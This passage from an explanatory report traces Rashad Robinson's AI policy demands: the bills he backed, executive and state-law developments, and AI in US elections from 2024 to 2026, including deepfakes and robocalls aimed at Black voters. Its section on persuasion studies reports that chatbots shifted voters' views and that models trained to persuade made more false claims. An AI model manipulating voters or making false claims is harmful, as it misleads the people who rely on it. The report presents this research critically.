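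Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked for the medical AI company Abridge, thought general AI rules would be too blunt. He asked for policies aimed at particular applications and warned of a "curse of generality". Robinson's examples partly support Lipton's view. Testing a mortgage system for bias requires data on credit and debts, while testing the hospital software required data on patients' illnesses, so a single test written into law would suit neither.

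Congress could require companies to test every system that makes important decisions and leave the details to agencies that know each field. The Algorithmic Accountability Act takes roughly this approach, although it leaves the details to a single agency, the FTC. A separate law for each application would be more precise, but Congress would have to keep passing new ones.

### What became of his demands

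In May 2024 the forum's four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation. They took up several of Robinson's subjects but made few commitments. They encouraged committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary", and to investigate AI in housing while recognising the usefulness of existing laws. They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unintended bias. On the environment, they suggested adding data centres' energy use to a voluntary government survey.

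The senators were more specific about money, and wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They also supported a comprehensive privacy law, but did not mention discrimination among the issues it should address. They endorsed several bills by name, but none of Robinson's four.

Those four bills have since made little progress:

- **Algorithmic Accountability Act.** Its supporters introduced it again in the Senate in June 2025 and in the House that September. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the Senate version after its referral to committee, and LegiScan shows none on the House version, whose 31 sponsors are all Democrats. Both versions will lapse in January 2027.
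- **American Data Privacy and Protection Act.** It never reached a vote of the full House. Lawmakers drafted a successor in 2024, then removed its civil rights protections, and House leaders cancelled the committee vote.
- **Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act.** It lapsed in January 2025 without a vote.
- **Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.** The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, as a letter from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus recalls, but the Senate did not.

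The proposal to stop agencies buying data is still being debated as part of the dispute over Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, by the government watchdog group POGO, describes two bipartisan surveillance bills that would address such purchases. In April 2026 the House voted to renew Section 702 for three years without that change, according to *42 Dems Vote for Trump's Surveillance Agenda* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress. The authority nevertheless lapsed on 12 June, although collection continues under a one-year court certification, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Supporters of Section 702 hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that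 they wanted to act before a new Democratic majority could reform the programme.

Robinson was right to worry about relying on an executive order. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That April he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. Under these rules, a policy that treats everyone alike can still be illegal if it hurts one racial group more than others without a good enough reason. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights regulations for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police departments.

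This matters for AI because software can disadvantage Black people without using race and without anyone intending it. It also weakens Huddleston's argument, because existing law offers less protection when the government stops enforcing part of it. People can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under some laws, including housing and employment laws, but they have to find the evidence and pay for a lawyer.

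The White House has also tried to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and claimed it might force AI models to give false answers.

In his NewsOne article, Robinson responded to the White House's plans by calling for "a floor, not a ceiling". A floor works like the federal minimum wage, which states may exceed, whereas a ceiling would prevent a state from protecting its residents better than Congress does. Technology companies reasonably object to fifty different sets of rules, but one national standard would help Robinson's cause only if it covered discrimination at least as well as the state laws it replaced.

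The main proposals in Congress during 2026 addressed other dangers. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk for developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These are binding rules of the kind Robinson wanted, but they probably wouldn't cover a company that sells tenant scores.

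Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House proposal is closer to Robinson's argument about incentives because it would make harm more expensive for the companies that cause it.

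Some AI companies now want legislation too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. His call for legal limits on his own industry fits Robinson's view that voluntary promises are not enough. But Amodei's proposals apply to the laboratories that build the most powerful models, while most of the harms in Robinson's Senate statement came from banks, landlords, hospitals and police departments using much simpler software.

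## What did he say about AI and Black voters, and what happened in the elections?

In August 2024 Robinson warned that AI tools were not ready for that year's election. AI-made deception reached voters, but it was a small share of the false material that fact-checkers and researchers recorded in 2024, and nobody has shown that it changed an election result. Paid AI advertising barely existed that year but became common in the 2026 midterms. Most of this evidence is about voters in general, and very little of it shows whether AI has kept Black Americans from voting or changed how they vote.

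### Meetings with technology executives

The Guardian reported that Robinson had met Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and senior staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI. He wanted commitments on the AI tools that could affect the election. He made his remark about car recalls in the same interview. There is no public account of what the executives told him, so crediting any later company decision to these meetings would be a guess.

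Events that summer supported his view that the tools were not ready. After Joe Biden left the race in July, Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, wrongly told users that the deadline for getting on the ballot had passed in nine states. Five secretaries of state, who oversee elections, complained to Musk in an open letter. X then began sending people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. The error could have misled voters, though it seems to have been unintentional and so wasn't disinformation.

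The interview is Robinson's only known substantial comment on AI and voters from 2023 or 2024. His organisation made the detailed demands, and other civil rights leaders made most of the argument about Black voters.

### What Color Of Change demanded

In March 2024 the BBC reported on AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump surrounded by smiling Black supporters. Mark Kaye, a right-wing radio host in Florida, made one of them and told the BBC he was "a storyteller". Another showed Trump on a porch with young Black men. The X user who posted it wrote that Trump had stopped his motorcade to meet them. The post drew more than 1.4 million views, according to Common Dreams.

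Color Of Change responded by renewing its call for a ban on AI in political advertising. That ban would not have removed these pictures, because people had posted them as ordinary content. In a broader petition to large technology companies, the organisation also asked for a ban on political deepfakes and for disclosure of generative AI in other political content.

Even the broader rules would have been hard to apply. Brown and Klepper (2024) reported in *Fake images of Donald Trump with Black supporters highlight worries* that at least one picture began as satire before Trump supporters shared it as real. Nobody had linked the pictures to Trump's campaign, and some people close to him thought the pictures were hurting the campaign's outreach. Diante Johnson, president of the Black Conservative Federation, said it was "nonsensical" to think the campaign needed AI to show that Trump had Black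 support.

The pictures probably did not cause Trump's gains among Black voters. He won 15% of them in 2024, up from 8% in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center's study of confirmed voters. But 22% of Black respondents in a swing-state poll had already said they would vote for him by the time of the BBC report.

Color Of Change wrote a separate petition to the heads of AI companies. In Color Of Change's *Tell AI Companies*, which is undated but concerns the 2024 election, the organisation made five demands:

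- send people to verifiable sources of election information;
- ban the use of generative AI to make election deepfakes;
- keep improving filters for election falsehoods, and set limits that make disinformation campaigns harder to create;
- work with social media platforms on stricter rules against deepfakes, including stronger labels;
- work openly with civil rights groups to understand threats to Black communities and find solutions.

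All five ask companies to regulate themselves, which Robinson elsewhere said was not enough. But with an election months away, a company could change its rules much faster than Congress could pass a law. Companies also have more freedom to restrict political speech than the government does. In 2025, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on free speech grounds.

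### Why Black voters?

Damon Hewitt and Melanie Campbell made the case about Black voters at the Senate's forum on elections, held the same day as Robinson's forum on privacy and liability. Campbell leads the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, which encourages Black Americans to vote. *Statement of Melanie L. Campbell* (Campbell, 2023) cites the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives targeted African Americans more than any other group in 2016. The operatives used ordinary online advertising and thousands of fake accounts. The Brennan Center describes how such operatives sometimes pose as members of the group they are targeting and urge a boycott of the election.

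The committee established who the Russians targeted but not how many people stayed home as a result. Color Of Change made a much stronger claim in its petition to AI companies, writing that efforts to keep Black voters out had made the 2016 result possible. Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the Russian posts in their Twitter feeds and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. However, the study covered only Twitter, where strong Republicans saw most of the posts, so it provides little evidence about Black voters who saw Russian material on Facebook or Instagram.

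Hewitt concentrated on a 2020 case in which two right-wing activists, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, tried to discourage postal voting with 85,000 robocalls, aimed mostly at Black Americans. The recorded voice claimed that police would use postal voters' details to carry out warrants, credit card companies to collect debts, and health officials to force people to be vaccinated. The callers targeted historically Black zip codes, hired a Black voice actor and pretended to represent a civil rights organisation.

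According to *Damon Hewitt's Statement to the U.S. Senate's AI Insight Forum*, the actor cost a few hundred dollars and the calls cost $1,000, or just over a cent each. AI could not have made the scheme much cheaper, since a cloned voice would have saved only the actor's fee. Hewitt was more worried that a cloned voice could sound like an election official, a public figure or even a relative. Generative AI could also write the message in several languages and follow the call with matching emails and advertisements.

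Better targeting would cost more. Hewitt said lists of Black voters could cost as little as 8 cents a person. At that price, a list of 85,000 people would cost $6,800, several times the price of the calls. A list is more precise than a zip code, which includes people of other races and misses Black voters who live elsewhere.

A federal court ordered a stop to the calls and ruled in March 2023 that Burkman and Wohl had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, a civil rights law of 1871. This partly supports the objection that existing law already covers AI-assisted voter intimidation. But the ruling came more than two years after the election. Hewitt asked senators to imagine a fake call on election day telling people that their polling place had lost power and that voting would resume the next day. A court ruling after the election could not restore the votes of people who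 believed such a call.

Besides deepfakes, Overton (2025), in *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses language models that serve language minorities badly, AI surveillance that frightens people away from politics, and bias in election administration. The bias in election administration resembles Robinson's Senate argument about predictive systems. For example, an election office might use software to look for duplicate registrations. If the software relies too heavily on names, it will wrongly flag more people in groups where many share the same surnames.

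### Organisers who wanted to use AI

Some Black and Latino organisers saw AI as a way to reach people whom campaigns usually miss. Quentin James, who co-founded the Collective PAC to help elect Black candidates, used chatbots to contact voters. NextGen America, a youth voting organisation, built a chatbot called Vote-E that answered questions about registration and deadlines. Young people could use it on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, or reach it through the streams of Black and Latino gaming influencers (Keenan, 2024, *Democrats Tap AI To Close Voter Gap Among Latine And Black Youth*).

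Mi Familia Vota, a Latino voting organisation, used AI to talk with voters in English and Spanish on WhatsApp. It analysed the conversations to learn which issues mattered to people and adjusted its messages. Its chief executive, Héctor Sánchez Barba, told the Guardian that this was about using AI "for good and to save our democracy", according to The Latin Times. The method is similar to the targeting Hewitt feared, since both depend on learning what moves a particular group. They differ in how the sender uses that knowledge, which voters can't always see.

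Campbell shared some of the organisers' optimism. She told senators that chatbots could give quick answers to communities that struggle to get election information, provided the answers were reliable.

Some evidence suggests that a carefully built tool can help. In a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, researchers tested an AI voter guide that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. People who used it reported a stronger intention to vote than a comparison group did, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. The result concerns voters in general, and people who say they will vote don't always do so.

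General-purpose chatbots did much worse early that year. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, testers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 on 25 January 2024 whether they could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas. It said yes, although Texas bans campaign clothing at polling places. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds of its answers wrong. When asked where to vote in zip code 19121, a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed. That answer shows how a chatbot could mislead Black voters without anyone targeting them, though one answer doesn't establish a racial pattern.

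### What the companies promised

Meta and Microsoft made their first election promises around the time of the Senate forum. According to Miller, Microsoft announced measures against deepfakes of politicians on 7 November 2023, and Meta said the next day that it would require advertisers to disclose political ads made or altered with AI.

In the main agreement, signed at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X promised to take reasonable precautions against deceptive AI election content. According to Just Security, they defined this as convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake what a candidate or official said or did, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The accord had no penalties. Its definition also left out written text, so chatbots' wrong answers to voters did not violate it, and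 the test of GPT-4 took place three weeks before the signing.

The companies' record was mixed. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates in the month before the election, and sent people to the voting information site CanIVote.org in about a million responses. This roughly matches Color Of Change's first demand, although the figures come from the company and don't show how many requests got through. Earlier in the year, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate used popular image generators to make pictures of Biden stuffing a ballot box and of armed militia members at polling places. Brown and Klepper noted that many of the programs had rules against such images.

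X did worse. In July 2024 Musk shared the parody video of Harris, in which a cloned voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The video's maker had labelled it as parody, but Musk's post did not include the label, even though X had signed the accord and had its own rules against misleading synthetic media. Most viewers may have understood the joke, but Musk was one of the executives Robinson reportedly met, and he was poorly placed to enforce X's rules when he did not follow them himself.

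### How much AI deception was there in 2024?

Two counts suggest that AI played a small part in election misinformation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news sources, catalogued about 1,000 false claims about the US election and found that about 6% involved generative AI. Both counts miss content that nobody reported or checked, including private messages and most phone calls, which matter a great deal for voter suppression.

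In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as candidates using AI to translate their own speeches. In the deceptive cases, they found that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) had predicted something similar in February, when it argued that the main technological threat was the spread of falsehoods on social media, not their creation with AI.

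None of these counts can show whether AI changed votes. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had measurably affected the US result, but warned that they had too little data to rule it out. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know who saw a deepfake, which platforms rarely disclose, and how those people would have voted otherwise, which requires an experiment.

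There is even less evidence about Black voters. In an open letter published by Verified Voting (2026), a coalition told technology platforms that AI could reinforce voter suppression aimed at Black communities. The letter's footnotes cite an AI robocall that imitated Biden's voice, a fake video of Haitian voters, and racist text messages sent around the 2024 election. The robocall, which told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the January primary, shows that Hewitt was right about voice cloning, but New Hampshire has very few Black residents. The video showed a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting illegally in Georgia. US officials attributed it to Russia, and its makers may have used actors rather than AI. The texts told Black recipients, some of them schoolchildren, to report to a plantation to pick cotton. They arrived after the election, and sending them required only a bulk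 texting service.

These cases support Robinson's broader worry that people use new technology to attack Black Americans, but they don't show a large AI campaign to keep Black voters at home in 2024. Brown and Klepper also cited a warning from Stanford researchers that people who can't trust what they see online may start to dismiss reliable information too. That effect, which the researchers had not measured, could matter more in communities that already have good reasons to distrust institutions.

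### Can chatbots change votes?

Experiments published since the election give more reason for concern. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political ads. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

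In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less, which weakens the fear that AI will persuade people by using what it knows about them. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

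These results do not transfer easily to a real campaign, because the participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot and most voters would ignore one that a campaign sent them. The results also don't settle Hewitt's argument about targeting. Someone who wants to suppress Black votes only needs to find Black voters and send them a believable lie about when or where to vote, without tailoring an argument to each person. Testing this would require measuring turnout, and researchers can't ethically send real voters false information about voting.

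### The 2026 midterms

AI became a normal part of campaign advertising in 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 in 2024. Studies of the 2024 election therefore offer little guidance on paid AI advertising. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Some campaigns used AI as a cheap substitute for stock footage, while others used deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

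By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Color Of Change had wanted companies to ban AI from political ads and require disclosure elsewhere, but neither had become normal practice by 2026.

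Congress had not filled the gap. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced two bipartisan bills in 2023, one to require disclaimers on AI-made political ads and the other to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, but neither became law. Many states passed their own rules. Hewitt asked Congress for legislation in 2023 but now puts more weight on the states. He contributed an essay to *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026), by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, on why state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable.

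The spending figures don't show how many of the ads were deceptive, how many Black voters saw them or whether any discouraged people from voting. Platforms could help answer the first two questions by publishing who saw each AI-made ad. The coalition behind the 2026 letter asked for less specific information, in voluntary public reports on the election problems that platforms find.
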